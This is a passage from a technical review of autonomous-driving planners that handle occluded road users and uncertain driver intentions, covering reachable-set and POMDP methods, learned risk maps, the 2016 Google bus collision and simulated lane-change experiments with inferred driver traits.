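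In July 2026, Nyberg and colleagues built a similar idea into a planner that recalculates every 0.2 seconds. It builds a five-level tree of possible speed profiles over the next five seconds and keeps a branch only if it meets two conditions. First, the branch must be free of collisions if visible traffic moves as predicted and no hidden road user emerges. Second, the car must still be able to brake to a stop from the end of each segment without hitting anything in the reachable sets. The planner then picks the remaining branch with the lowest cost under the first condition's assumptions.

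At the blind junction, the optimistic branch would have the car continue across the main road at 17 km/h. The planner could keep this branch because the car can still stop until it is 3.1 metres from the lane, and by then it will be able to see 33 metres.

Nyberg and colleagues show by induction that the car can always stop safely, provided that the reachable sets include every state that a road user could reach. The car starts in a state from which it can stop safely. At each step, the planner either finds a new branch that ends in a safe stop or carries out the stop that it verified one step earlier. For the reachable sets to be complete, no road user can exceed the assumed limits on speed and acceleration. Nyberg and colleagues also assume that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight.

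The test used a simulated single-lane road over a crest, where the car's view falls from 50 metres to 15. The car starts at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) and needs 22.4 metres to stop from that speed, so it has to slow down in case a vehicle is stopped beyond the crest. With a view of 15 metres, it can travel at up to 11.3 metres per second (41 km/h) and still stop in time.

Of the three versions compared, the first ignored hidden vehicles and couldn't stop in time. The second added a safety filter, which checked the chosen path against the reachable sets and intervened if necessary. The filter did nothing for two seconds, then braked as hard as it could, whether or not anything was there. If the road was free, the car then accelerated rapidly until the filter restricted it again. The third version used the new planner, slowed down early and never needed the filter. Slowing steadily before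 the crest at about 1 m/s², a fifth of the car's full braking, would be enough.

Both the second and third versions stopped for the hidden vehicle, so planning for future views made the driving smoother but not safer in this test. Smoother driving can still matter for safety, because a driver behind doesn't expect a car to brake hard when the road is empty.

### The value of edging forward

Reachable sets ignore how likely a hidden vehicle is, whereas a POMDP planner uses the car's belief about what is behind the corner.

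Suppose that the car has stopped 4 metres before the lane, and that vehicles come from the left at 50 km/h, on average one every 100 metres. The car accelerates at 3 m/s². For each position, the table gives the length of hidden road from which a vehicle could reach the crossing before the car is clear, and the chance that at least one vehicle is there:

| Distance from the lane | View | Dangerous hidden stretch | Chance of a vehicle in it |
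|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 24 m | 15 m | 14% |
| 3.5 m | 28 m | 10 m | 10% |
| 3 m | 36 m | 2 m | 2% |
| 2.5 m | 60 m | none | 0% |

Creeping forward by one metre takes about a second and lowers the risk of hitting another vehicle or forcing it to brake from 14 percent to 2 percent. In about 13 percent of cases the car will see a vehicle and wait, perhaps for three seconds, so the average delay is 1.4 seconds. Creeping is worthwhile if avoiding either outcome is worth more than about 11 seconds of delay, and almost anyone would agree that it is.

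To decide whether gathering more information is worthwhile, the planner has to predict its own future observations. *Estimating Visibility from Alternate Perspectives for Motion Planning with Occlusions* (2024) describes an earlier POMDP planner that simulates how the car's field of view changes as it moves. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, gives the example of a car that doesn't know whether a pedestrian intends to cross. The planner gathers information about this only when the information is valuable enough.

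POMDP planners usually approximate the best policy by drawing samples. *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton and Cosgun, 2017) uses this approach to choose the acceleration of a car waiting to turn at a junction without traffic lights.

Nyberg and colleagues point out that sampling works badly for rare dangers. If a hidden vehicle is present in 1 of 1,000 cases and the planner simulates 500 possible futures, there is a 61 percent chance that none of them includes the vehicle. In that case, the planner chooses a path as if the road were certainly empty. Engineers can simulate dangerous cases more often and give each one less weight, but they first have to know which cases are dangerous.

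The 14 percent in the table also depends on the assumed traffic. Wang, Fernandez and Stiller's software, which simulates possible futures without solving a full POMDP, estimates the density of hidden traffic from the visible vehicles. If the car detects 3 vehicles on 300 metres of road, the software estimates an average of 0.2 vehicles on a hidden 20-metre stretch. This is reasonable where traffic is evenly spread. But the estimate can be too low if a traffic light around the corner has just turned green, because a group of cars may be approaching while the visible road is empty.

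### Learning where danger comes from

Engineers can also train a model to recognise dangerous corners. Human driving records contain too few events in which someone emerges from a hidden area, so Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) created such events artificially for *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*.

The researchers took recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, worked out which lanes the car couldn't see, and placed possible vehicles there with random positions and speeds. They used a diffusion model trained on real traffic to generate the vehicles' movements, steering it towards close encounters and penalising vehicles that left the road. From these trajectories they computed a risk for each half-metre square of the map. One part of the risk is high where many vehicles might drive, and the other is high where a vehicle might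 come close to the car's planned path.

A small network then learned to predict this risk from the map and the shape of the visible area. Each prediction takes 6.7 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. The planner multiplies the risk at each point by the square of the car's speed and adds the result to its other penalties, so halving the speed at a risky point cuts that penalty to a quarter. At the blind junction, the predicted risk should be high where the car crosses the main road, so the car would slow down before anyone appeared.

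Jia and colleagues published their results in May 2026. They trained the network on 1,000 scenes and tested it on 100 others. In each test scene, a hidden road user interacts with the car. Time to collision is the time until two road users would collide. A critical moment is a time step when the time to collision is below 3 seconds.

| Planner | Minimum time to collision | Average time to collision | Critical moments per scene |
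|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden traffic | 3.59 s | 7.59 s | 16.3 |
| Predicts paths of hidden vehicles (Scene Informer) | 4.32 s | 13.16 s | 14.4 |
| Speed limit from simplified reachable sets | 4.37 s | 9.09 s | 10.6 |
| Risk map without artificial events | 4.91 s | 11.57 s | 10.0 |
| Full risk map | 7.72 s | 35.14 s | 5.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the artificial events, since the same network trained only on the recordings did much worse. Scene Informer, a 2024 method, predicts where hidden vehicles will go. Jia and colleagues argue that nobody can predict one path accurately for a vehicle that may not exist, and that a map of risk is more stable.

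However, none of their measures includes lost time. A car can increase its time to collision by driving very slowly, and the published comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from driving slower. On a fourth measure, which adds up risk multiplied by speed, the planner with reachable sets did best, scoring 0.30 against 0.68 for the full risk map. Jia and colleagues attribute this to its cautious speeds. The car could change only its speed, and the other road users followed their recordings whatever it did, so the test doesn't show how real drivers would have responded.

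### Remembering who disappeared

Some hidden road users were visible a moment earlier. For example, a cyclist on the main road may ride behind a parked truck just as the car arrives at the junction. In *BeyondSight*, Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that about 30 percent of the road users in the nuScenes dataset are completely hidden or out of sensor range at any given time. Most end-to-end systems lose track of them, either gradually or immediately. The standard training labels contribute to this because they leave out anyone whom neither lidar nor radar can detect.

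BeyondSight, published in July 2026, keeps a list of road users and updates it in three steps. It first predicts each road user's new position from their previous motion, without using the new camera images. It then uses the images to correct the list and add new road users. Finally, it compares the predicted and corrected versions of each road user and keeps the one with the higher confidence. This means a cyclist behind a truck can stay on the list with no visual evidence.

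This requires training labels for people who were hidden from view. Papais and colleagues reconstructed the missing positions from the movements before and after each gap, which increased the number of labels from 932,000 to 1.33 million. Both BeyondSight and SparseDrive, the system it builds on, needed the new labels to detect hidden road users. On a scale from 0 to 1, SparseDrive scored 0 with the old labels and 0.021 with the new ones. Adding BeyondSight's steps raised the score to 0.249 with the new labels but left it at 0 with the old ones.

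The researchers then selected 600 samples in which a hidden road user's future path came within 12 metres of the car's planned path. The average distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took fell from 0.64 metres with SparseDrive to 0.56 with BeyondSight. The collision rate fell from 0.163 to 0.08. If these rates are percentages, like the others in the paper, they correspond to about one collision in 600 samples with SparseDrive and half a collision with BeyondSight. A fraction is possible because each rate is an average over three time spans. The difference is too small to show that memory prevents collisions.

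Memory can also become outdated. A cyclist who disappears from view at 5 metres per second will be 15 metres further on after three seconds, unless they stopped. Papais and colleagues acknowledge that their labels assume fairly continuous motion and may miss sudden stops and turns behind an obstacle, so the training doesn't prepare the system for cases where its memory is wrong. Memory also doesn't help with a car that has been behind the building since before the ego vehicle arrived, because the system never saw it.

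### Moving sideways to see sooner

Drivers sometimes shift within their lane to look past an obstacle. Engström and colleagues reproduced this in further simulations of their driver who approaches a parked bus with a 20 percent belief in a hidden pedestrian. Their model comes from active inference, a theory from neuroscience. The driver compares possible sequences of actions over the next four seconds and prefers those with the lowest expected free energy:

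expected free energy = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

Pragmatic value is high if the driver expects to see what they want, such as a speed near 10 metres per second, gentle acceleration and no conflict with a pedestrian. Epistemic value is how much the driver expects new observations to change their beliefs. If a single look will settle whether a pedestrian is there, epistemic value equals the entropy of the driver's current belief. That is 0.72 bits if the driver thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a pedestrian, and zero if the driver is already certain.

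When the simulated driver could only go straight, moving forward brought them closer to the destination and revealed the hidden spot after about 3 seconds. When the driver could also steer, they slowed down and moved left, away from the bus. They saw the spot after about 2 seconds and could speed up again sooner. The driver briefly left the preferred position in the middle of the lane to get information. A driver who was wrongly certain that nobody was there didn't move left, since they expected to learn nothing from it.

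The model is a POMDP with a separate reward for gaining information. In an ordinary POMDP, information has value only if it might improve a later action. The difference is small near a parked bus, where the information clearly affects the driver's speed. In a busier scene, this reward could lead a car to look at things that don't affect its driving.

These simulations demonstrate a mechanism. Any pedestrian could be at only one spot and always stepped out. Engström and colleagues plotted single runs selected at random, and they didn't compare the sideways move with recordings of real drivers.

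*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) objects to planners that leave their path for a better view, because expert drivers usually keep to theirs at intersections with a blocked view. Geometry suggests that either approach can be right, depending on how far to the side the obstruction is. When a driver passes a bus, the distance from which they first see a given spot behind it is proportional to the sideways gap between driver and bus, so widening the gap from 1.5 to 2.5 metres lets them see the spot from 67 percent further away. At the blind junction, where the corner is 12 metres to the side, a car that moves one metre to the right sees 32 metres of the main road only 17 centimetres earlier, or less than 0.04 seconds at 17 km/h. Slowing down or creeping forward is far more useful there.

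### When the assumptions fail

Suppose a motorcyclist comes along the main road at 90 km/h. If the car has assumed that traffic goes no faster than 60 km/h and approaches at 16 km/h, it sees 41 metres of empty road when it decides and needs about 2.5 seconds to get clear. The motorcyclist covers 61 metres in that time, so a rider just out of view would have to brake hard. The proof of safety was correct for traffic up to 60 km/h, but it didn't cover this rider. A POMDP planner would do better only if its prior gave such speeds enough weight, and the risk map only if its artificial events included them. BeyondSight could help if its cameras had seen the motorcycle before the building hid it.

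*I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) describes the usual choice as one between set-based methods, which can disrupt traffic, and probabilistic methods, which can't guarantee safety. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both problems with a simulation in which pedestrians walk out from behind a parked truck at random times. A worst-case controller, which brakes whenever the estimated risk is above zero, took 55.5 seconds to get past the truck and had no collisions in 50 trials. The paper's own controller, which allows a collision risk of up to 10 percent, took 26.9 seconds and was safe in 98 percent of trials, a failure rate of one in 50. At that rate, a car that met ten such crossings a day would hit someone about every five days. A usable tolerance would have to be thousands of times smaller, which would probably also reduce the time saved.

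Fifty trials are also too few to separate the methods well. A cruise controller that ignored hidden pedestrians had no collisions in the same setting, although it hit someone in 26 percent of trials when it started closer and faster. A planner based on reachable sets, which should have been safe by design, had collisions in 6 percent of trials in the first setting and 18 percent in another. Wang, Jia and colleagues attribute these collisions to inaccuracies in the planner's model of the car's own movement. A safety guarantee about hidden pedestrians is of little use if the car takes longer to stop than assumed in the proof.

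Their own controller had the opposite advantage, because it used the same distribution of pedestrian arrival times as the simulation. On a real street, engineers would have to estimate this distribution. If pedestrians came out twice as often as expected, the risk would be roughly twice what the car calculated, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

Engineers can limit the damage from a bad prior by relying on it for fewer decisions. The software by Wang, Fernandez and Stiller uses worst-case sets to determine whether the car may cross, and uses probabilities only to help choose how it approaches. It simulates 500 possible futures for each of three approaches: a fast one with late braking, a steady one, and an early slowdown. It then weighs speed, comfort, risk and politeness the way human drivers in the recordings seem to. If the prior is wrong, the car may have to brake hard at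 the last moment, but it should still be able to stop.

They tested this on 824 vehicles at an intersection where buildings and parked cars block the view in every direction:

| Approach | Average speed | Cases with hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Always steady | 5.33 m/s | 2.5% |
| Always fast | 5.86 m/s | 30.3% |
| Chosen by the software | 5.66 m/s | 7.3% |

The software kept more than half of the fast approach's speed advantage with about a quarter of its hard braking. Wang, Fernandez and Stiller think human drivers make a similar trade-off, and would rather brake hard once in 100 uncertain crossings than brake gently in all of them when 99 turn out to be clear.

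## Drivers who may or may not yield: a bus collision and a lane-change experiment

A self-driving car may be unable to predict whether another driver will yield, even with that driver's vehicle in full view. On 14 February 2016 in Mountain View, California, a Lexus that Google was testing pulled out in front of a city bus and hit its side. Google's car project, which became Waymo later that year, had blamed other drivers for earlier collisions but accepted part of the responsibility for this one.

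Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016) gives the project's own account. The Lexus was about to turn right from a lane wide enough for two lines of traffic. A few weeks earlier, engineers had taught the cars to hug the right edge of such lanes, as human drivers do, so that traffic going straight could pass. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path along the curb, and the Lexus stopped. After the light turned green, it waited for several cars to pass, then angled back towards the middle of the lane. Google's report to the state, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *It had to happen eventually* (2016), put the Lexus at less than 2 mph and the bus at about 15 mph when they collided. Nobody was hurt.

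The sensors worked and nothing blocked their view. *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (Pritchard, 2016) quotes Chris Urmson, the head of the project: "We saw the bus, we tracked the bus." The software predicted that the bus would yield because the Lexus was ahead of it. The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, also expected it to yield and didn't intervene.

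The bus could probably have stopped. According to Google's report, the impact came about three seconds after the test driver saw the bus. At 15 mph, a bus covers 20 metres in that time. If its driver had taken one second to react, moderate braking, at 1.7 m/s², would have been enough. The outcome therefore depended on what the bus driver noticed and decided.

The bus driver's reasons aren't public. The driver may have been unwilling to yield or, as Google suggested, may have expected the Lexus to stay where it was. According to Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car hit a bus*, Urmson said that from the bus driver's point of view there was plenty of room to pass. If so, even a very courteous driver would have had no reason to slow down, and knowing the driver's character wouldn't have helped the Lexus much. The transit agency concluded from the bus's cameras that its driver was not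 responsible. Pritchard (2016) reported in *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* that the footage shows little more than a car length between the bus and the vehicle ahead. The driver therefore doesn't seem to have been opening a gap.

Google changed its software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. Motor Authority reported that it also added 3,500 new tests, while Fortune (2016) reported 3,500 hours of tests. The car can't directly observe whether a driver is willing to yield, so the software uses the vehicle's size as evidence. But this only adjusts the starting estimate for buses in general. To learn whether a particular bus driver is likely to yield, the car has to observe what the bus does.

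Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 percent of drivers in this position yield. Of those who yield, 80 percent visibly slow down within a second, and so do 10 percent of those who don't. If the bus hasn't slowed after one second, the probability that it will yield falls to 0.70 × 0.20 / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.90), or 34 percent. A car moving at 2 mph can stop within about 15 centimetres, so the Lexus could have acted on this evidence almost until the collision. In its account, Google didn't mention whether the software revised its prediction as the bus came closer. Urmson later described the mistake as "making an assumption about what the other car was going to do", in a talk that Gizmodo covered in *What Google's Self-Driving Car Team Learned From Hitting That Bus*.

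### Simulated drivers on a four-lane freeway

Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, used a simulation to measure how much better a car would drive if it knew more about the drivers around it. The ego vehicle starts in the right lane of a four-lane freeway and has to reach the left lane quickly, without making any vehicle brake harder than 4 m/s². The simulation covers 50 metres of road ahead of the ego vehicle and 50 metres behind, with up to ten vehicles. Every 0.75 seconds, the planner chooses whether to change speed and whether to start a lane change.

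Two sets of equations control the other vehicles. The Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, sets each vehicle's acceleration:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g*/g)²]

g* = g₀ + Tv + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its driver's desired speed, and g the gap to the vehicle ahead. The exponent δ is usually 4. The desired gap g* is the sum of a distance g₀ kept even at a standstill, a time gap T multiplied by the speed, and an extra margin if the driver is closing on the vehicle ahead at a speed Δv. The driver's maximum acceleration is a, and b is the braking the driver finds comfortable. On an empty road, the last term in the first equation vanishes and the vehicle settles at its desired speed. When the gap is shorter than g*, the same term slows the vehicle.

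The second model is MOBIL, short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane change". A driver changes lanes only if the vehicle that would then be behind doesn't have to brake harder than a set limit, and if

own gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

where each gain is a change in acceleration and p is the driver's politeness. Suppose that changing lanes would let a driver accelerate by an extra 0.5 m/s², make the new follower brake at 0.8 m/s², and give the old follower an extra 0.1 m/s². With a politeness of 0, the total is 0.5 and the driver moves over. With a politeness of 1, the total is −0.2 and the driver stays.

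Sunberg and colleagues took most of their parameter values from *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) by Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, and adjusted some to put the normal driver exactly halfway between the extremes.

| Parameter | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ | 27.8 m/s (100 km/h) | 33.3 m/s (120 km/h) | 38.9 m/s (140 km/h) |
| Time gap T | 2.0 s | 1.5 s | 1.0 s |
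| Standstill distance g₀ | 4 m | 2 m | 0 m |
| Maximum acceleration a | 0.8 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking b | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| Politeness p | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Braking imposed on a new follower, at most | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| Gain needed to change lanes | 0.2 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² | 0 m/s² |

This knowledge affects how closely the ego vehicle can merge. For example, two drivers might both travel at 33.3 m/s and have all the normal values except the time gap, which is 1 second for one and 2 seconds for the other. If the ego vehicle merges 35 metres ahead at the same speed, the equations predict that the 1-second driver will brake at 1.4 m/s² and the 2-second driver at 5.4 m/s², which counts as hard braking. The ego vehicle can merge as close as 21 metres ahead of the 1-second driver without making them brake hard, but it needs 41 metres for the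 2-second driver. A planner that has to allow for both must therefore pass up gaps between 21 and 41 metres.

In this model, an aggressive driver can be easier to merge in front of than a timid one, because aggressive drivers accept shorter gaps. The problem is that they approach faster. An aggressive driver travelling at 35 m/s will brake at 5.1 m/s² if the ego vehicle merges 50 metres ahead at 28 m/s.

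### Inferring aggressiveness from motion

Sunberg and colleagues estimated each driver's traits with a particle filter. The filter represents the belief about a driver by a large collection of guesses, called particles, and updates it every 0.75 seconds:

1. It starts with 1,000 particles, each containing a value for every parameter in the table.
2. For each particle, it uses the driver models to predict the vehicle's next speed and lane, adding random noise.
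3. It gives the particle a weight of exp(−(speed error)² / (2 × 0.5²)), where 0.5 m/s is the standard deviation of the noise. If the particle predicted the wrong lane, it multiplies the weight by 0.2.
4. It draws a new collection, picking particles in proportion to their weights, and slightly alters a tenth of them so that the collection doesn't shrink to copies of a few guesses.

A particle whose prediction is off by 0.5 m/s gets a weight of 0.61, and one that is off by 1.5 m/s gets 0.011. The first is about 55 times as likely to be selected in each draw. This process applies Bayes' rule through sampling. After a few rounds, the particles cluster around values that explain the vehicle's movements.

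However, the filter can only learn about traits that affect those movements. On an empty road, the 1-second driver and the 2-second driver both hold 33.3 m/s, so particles for either time gap get equal weights however long the ego vehicle observes them. If the ego vehicle merges 35 metres ahead, the drivers' speeds differ by 3 m/s after a single time step, which is six times the standard deviation of the noise. The filter can then tell them apart at once, but by then the ego vehicle has merged and the 2-second driver is braking hard.

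### A normal driver, a best guess, a belief and the truth

Sunberg and colleagues compared four ways of planning. All of them used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the current situation and spends more simulations on the actions that have gone well so far. They differed in what the planner had to go on:

- The baseline gave every driver the normal values.
- The best-guess planner took the particle with the highest weight and treated it as certain.
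- The full-belief planner drew different traits from the filter in different simulated futures, and allowed for what the car would observe later.
- The omniscient planner received every driver's true values, which set an approximate upper limit on performance.

A more aggressive planner crosses sooner but causes more hard braking. To compare the planners fairly, the researchers ran each with six penalties for hard braking, 500 times per penalty, and plotted the average crossing time against the average number of hard brakes.

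The experiment also varied how strongly the drivers' traits were correlated. In the first population, each parameter was drawn independently between its timid and aggressive values, so a fast driver could be polite and keep a long gap. In the second, a single number, aggressiveness, set all the parameters. The third was in between, with a correlation of 0.75.

In the uncorrelated population, at an average of 0.5 hard brakes per crossing, the omniscient planner reached the left lane 9.0 seconds sooner than the baseline, cutting the crossing time by 50 percent, from about 18 seconds to 9. Three lane changes alone take 4.5 seconds, so full knowledge cut the remaining time from about 13.5 seconds to 4.5. Full knowledge could also make the driving gentler. For crossings that averaged 10 seconds, it reduced hard brakes by 0.40 per crossing, also 50 percent.

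The full-belief planner closed about half of the gap between the baseline and the omniscient planner, while the best-guess planner did little better than the baseline. Both planners closed the whole gap in the perfectly correlated population, and most of it when the correlation was 0.75.

Part of the full-belief planner's lead over the best guess may come from extra computation, since it ran 2,500 search iterations at each step and the other planners ran 500. The half-closed gap is also an average over a test that allowed the planners a great deal of hard braking. A car that made someone brake hard on half its crossings would be unacceptable on a real freeway. The improvement could be larger or smaller under a stricter limit.

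### What speed gives away

Correlation matters so much because some traits are easy to observe and others aren't. The simulated drivers spend most of their time near their desired speed, and each new vehicle enters the simulation at that speed, with noise of 0.5 m/s. One speed reading is therefore usually enough to estimate the desired speed to within 1 m/s, out of a range of 11 m/s. But a driver's reaction to a merge can't be observed until another vehicle merges.

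If the traits are perfectly correlated, a driver's preferred speed determines all the others. A driver who wants to travel at 30 m/s is a fifth of the way from timid to aggressive, and so must have a time gap of about 1.8 seconds and a politeness of about 0.8. If the traits are independent, the same driver could have any time gap from 1 to 2 seconds. At a correlation of 0.75, knowing one trait exactly still leaves another with about two thirds of its original spread (√(1 − 0.75²) = 0.66). It is therefore striking that the planners recovered most of the loss.

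Google's change after the bus collision relied on the same principle, but used vehicle size as the cue instead of speed. A simulation can't establish how well such cues work, because that depends on real drivers. Sunberg and colleagues called perfect correlation "rather unrealistic" and asked for detailed studies of how traits correlate among real drivers.

Other researchers have simply chosen a population of drivers. *StylePredict* (2020) gave conservative drivers a desired speed of 25 m/s and aggressive drivers 40 m/s. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) gave every driver a desired speed of 30 m/s but varied the time gap from 0.5 to 3 seconds, so a driver's speed on an open road would reveal nothing about the gap they keep. In *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based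 Prediction* (2023), a single aggressiveness value makes a driver both faster and more inclined to tailgate, and this built-in correlation makes inference easy. A planner's success in one of these simulations may depend as much on the chosen population as on the planner.

The best-guess planner did badly in the uncorrelated population because it ignored the uncertainty in its estimates. If the 1-second and 2-second time gaps are about equally likely, it picks one and plans as if that value were certain. About half the time, the choice is wrong and the planner either causes a hard brake or passes up a usable gap.

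*PODDP* (Qiu, Zhao and Baker, 2019) shows how arbitrary planning on a best guess can be. A simulated car had to change lanes near another driver, who was either "Nice" and would slow down for others or "Aggressive" and would not. The starting belief favoured Aggressive, so the best-guess planner slowed down at once and lost its chance to pass, even when the driver was Nice. Over 1,000 runs its average cost was 130, compared with 121 for a planner that kept the probabilities of both types and prepared for both outcomes. When the researchers set the starting belief at 51 percent Nice, the best-guess planner passed Nice drivers, but its cost rose to 143.

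Another planner weighed both possibilities by their probability but searched for a single fixed sequence of actions, and it had the highest cost of all, 152. The planner with the lowest cost also used the probabilities, but it planned different actions depending on what it would observe next.

### Treating a driver's character as chance

In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) repeated the lane-change experiment with a more realistic goal. The ego vehicle had to reach the left lane within 1,000 metres, as it might before an exit. They ran 5,000 simulations for each setting and counted a run as unsafe if any vehicle braked hard or dropped below 15 m/s.

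One of the new planners was a direct test of treating epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric, because it planned as if each driver received new traits at random at every time step. Under that assumption, a driver who had just left a long gap was no more likely than anyone else to leave one next time, so observing drivers could not improve the planner's predictions. The planner was safe but overcautious, and it never reached the left lane in more than 80 percent of runs. The planner that assumed every driver had normal trait values usually reached the lane but caused many unsafe situations.

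Compared with these two, the full-belief planner typically either halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50 percent. The full-belief planner and the one that redrew the traits used the same uncertainty about each driver, so the gain came from treating traits as fixed, which let the car learn about them.

The 2020 experiment also included QMDP, an approximation that requires less computation. It accounts for current uncertainty but assumes that the next observation will reveal everything, so a QMDP planner has no reason to take an action just to gain information. Such actions were rarely needed in this test because ordinary driving already provided information. The full-belief planner performed clearly better than QMDP only when the traits were uncorrelated.

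Sunberg and Kochenderfer then tested the planners with wrong assumptions about the population of drivers. Assuming the wrong correlation between driver traits did little harm. The planners did much worse when the real drivers were more varied than assumed, for example with time gaps from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds instead of 1 to 2. Overestimating the variety barely reduced performance. Sunberg and Kochenderfer concluded that engineers should assume a wider range of drivers than they expect.

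### Drivers who can refuse

All of these tests varied the parameter values in the driver models but kept the equations. The simulated drivers follow the same models that the filter and the planner use, which Sunberg and Kochenderfer named as the main weakness of their work. A filter that searches for the right parameter values will do well if they exist, but the equations may not fit real drivers with any values.

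Crashes were also impossible in both experiments. The driver models always braked in time, and the software removed any action by the ego vehicle that would lead to a crash and reduced the random noise whenever the noise would have caused one. Sunberg and colleagues argued that a real car would have a separate system to prevent crashes, and that nobody had a good model of how people drive in the moments before one. Without crashes to count, the experiments had to use hard braking as a proxy for danger. Every simulated driver noticed the ego vehicle once it was in front and slowed down, so a simulation with these rules could not have produced the bus collision.

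Two years after the first experiment, Kochenderfer's group at Stanford added drivers who refuse to make room. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, extended the Intelligent Driver Model with a cooperation level c between 0 and 1. A driver on the main road makes room for a merging car if

merging car's time to the merge point < c × driver's own time to the merge point

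If the merging car is 4 seconds from the merge point and the driver is 5 seconds from it, a driver with c above 0.8 treats the merging car as the vehicle ahead and slows down. A driver with c = 0.5 would do so only if the merging car were less than 2.5 seconds away, and one with c = 0 ignores it until it has passed the merge point.

Bouton and colleagues simulated traffic moving at about 5 m/s with some gaps below 2 metres, so the ego vehicle could often merge only if another driver let it in. They trained its policy by trial and error. When they began training in dense traffic, the car learned to stand still on the ramp, which avoided collisions but meant it never merged, so they started with lighter traffic and added vehicles gradually. The policy performed better when it was given a running estimate of each driver's willingness to yield, and it got stuck less often than a planner that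 searched through possible futures while driving.

Kruse, Yel and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior*, combined these drivers with the particle filter and tested a situation much like the one in Mountain View. The ego vehicle is slightly ahead of a car on the main road, and the two are on course to meet at the merge point. The other driver either always yields or never does. Each strategy faced 250 drivers of each kind, with these rates of hard braking:

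| Strategy | Driver yields | Driver doesn't yield |
|---|---|---|
| Infer willingness to yield | 0% | 0% |
| Assume the driver won't yield | 0% | 0% |
| Assume the driver will yield | 0.4% | 65.2% |
| Ignore the question | 4.0% | 100% |

Assuming that the other driver would yield, as Google's software and test driver both did, was clearly dangerous. But the experiment doesn't show that inferring a driver's willingness is better than always expecting a refusal, since neither strategy led to any hard brakes. With zero in 250 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent by the rule of three. The cautious assumption also caused no delay here, because the ego vehicle could speed up and merge ahead of the other car. Inference is most useful where caution would cause long delays, as in Bouton and colleagues' dense traffic, where there was often no gap to speed up into and a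 car that expected nobody to yield would have been stuck.

### Tests on recorded traffic

In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues from the same group tested the driver model on recordings of real drivers on a busy Los Angeles freeway and on freer-flowing German highways. A particle filter estimated each driver's desired speed and the amount of random variation in their driving. The researchers then simulated five seconds of traffic and compared the simulated vehicles' positions with those in the recordings.

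| Method | Position error, US freeway | Position error, German highways |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model, standard values | 27.8 m | 18.3 m |
| Intelligent Driver Model, filtered values | 5.9 m | 8.0 m |
| Constant speed | 6.2 m | 2.4 m |

Fitting the model to individual drivers made it far more accurate than using the standard values. But assuming that every vehicle would keep its current speed was more than three times as accurate as the fitted model on the German highways, and almost as accurate on the US freeway. These results weaken the case that a few parameters describe how people drive. In dense traffic, however, the constant-speed assumption led to more than 100 collisions between simulated vehicles, while the driver model led to none.

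Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspected that the problem came from the time gap and the minimum distance, which determine how a driver reacts to a merge. They had left both at default values, so the highway tests didn't show whether the filter could recover these traits from real traffic. The filter was also slow, taking 30 seconds to process five seconds of driving by 20 vehicles.

The experiments also assumed that a driver's traits stay the same. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* had already noted that people change their driving over time, for instance out of frustration after a long traffic jam. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) models drivers who meet a self-driving car repeatedly and adapt to it. It separately tracks a driver's current strategy, which can change quickly, and their opinion of the car, which changes slowly. A driver who learns that the car always backs off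 may stop letting it in, which would make an estimate of their courtesy from the first meeting out of date.

Recent planners still estimate other drivers' traits, though not always their aggressiveness. *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) classifies the driving style of the car behind in the target lane, and other groups learn driving styles from recorded human driving. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) distinguishes aggressive, neutral and cooperative drivers, and its car moves to provoke reactions that reveal which type a driver is.

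*Vec-QMDP* (2026) represents each nearby vehicle by several possible trajectories from a trained predictor, rather than by named driver traits. The planner compares nine manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or shifting a metre to one side, against samples of these trajectories over the next eight seconds. This avoids assuming that drivers follow the equations of the Intelligent Driver Model, but the quality of the planner's belief then depends on the predictor's training data. The planner also uses the QMDP approximation, so it assigns no value to taking time to find out whether a bus driver will yield.

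## Learning to read and imitate human drivers

Recordings of traffic show where vehicles went and how fast, but not why. If a car stays in a closing lane until the last moment and then squeezes in, the driver may be aggressive, late or too busy talking to notice the sign. Where people customarily use both lanes until one ends, the driver may just be following local practice.

In *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks*, DeCastro, Gopinath and colleagues (2022) note that large driving datasets often contain no direct measures of driver traits, partly because of privacy and cost, and that most ordinary trips don't reveal differences between individuals.

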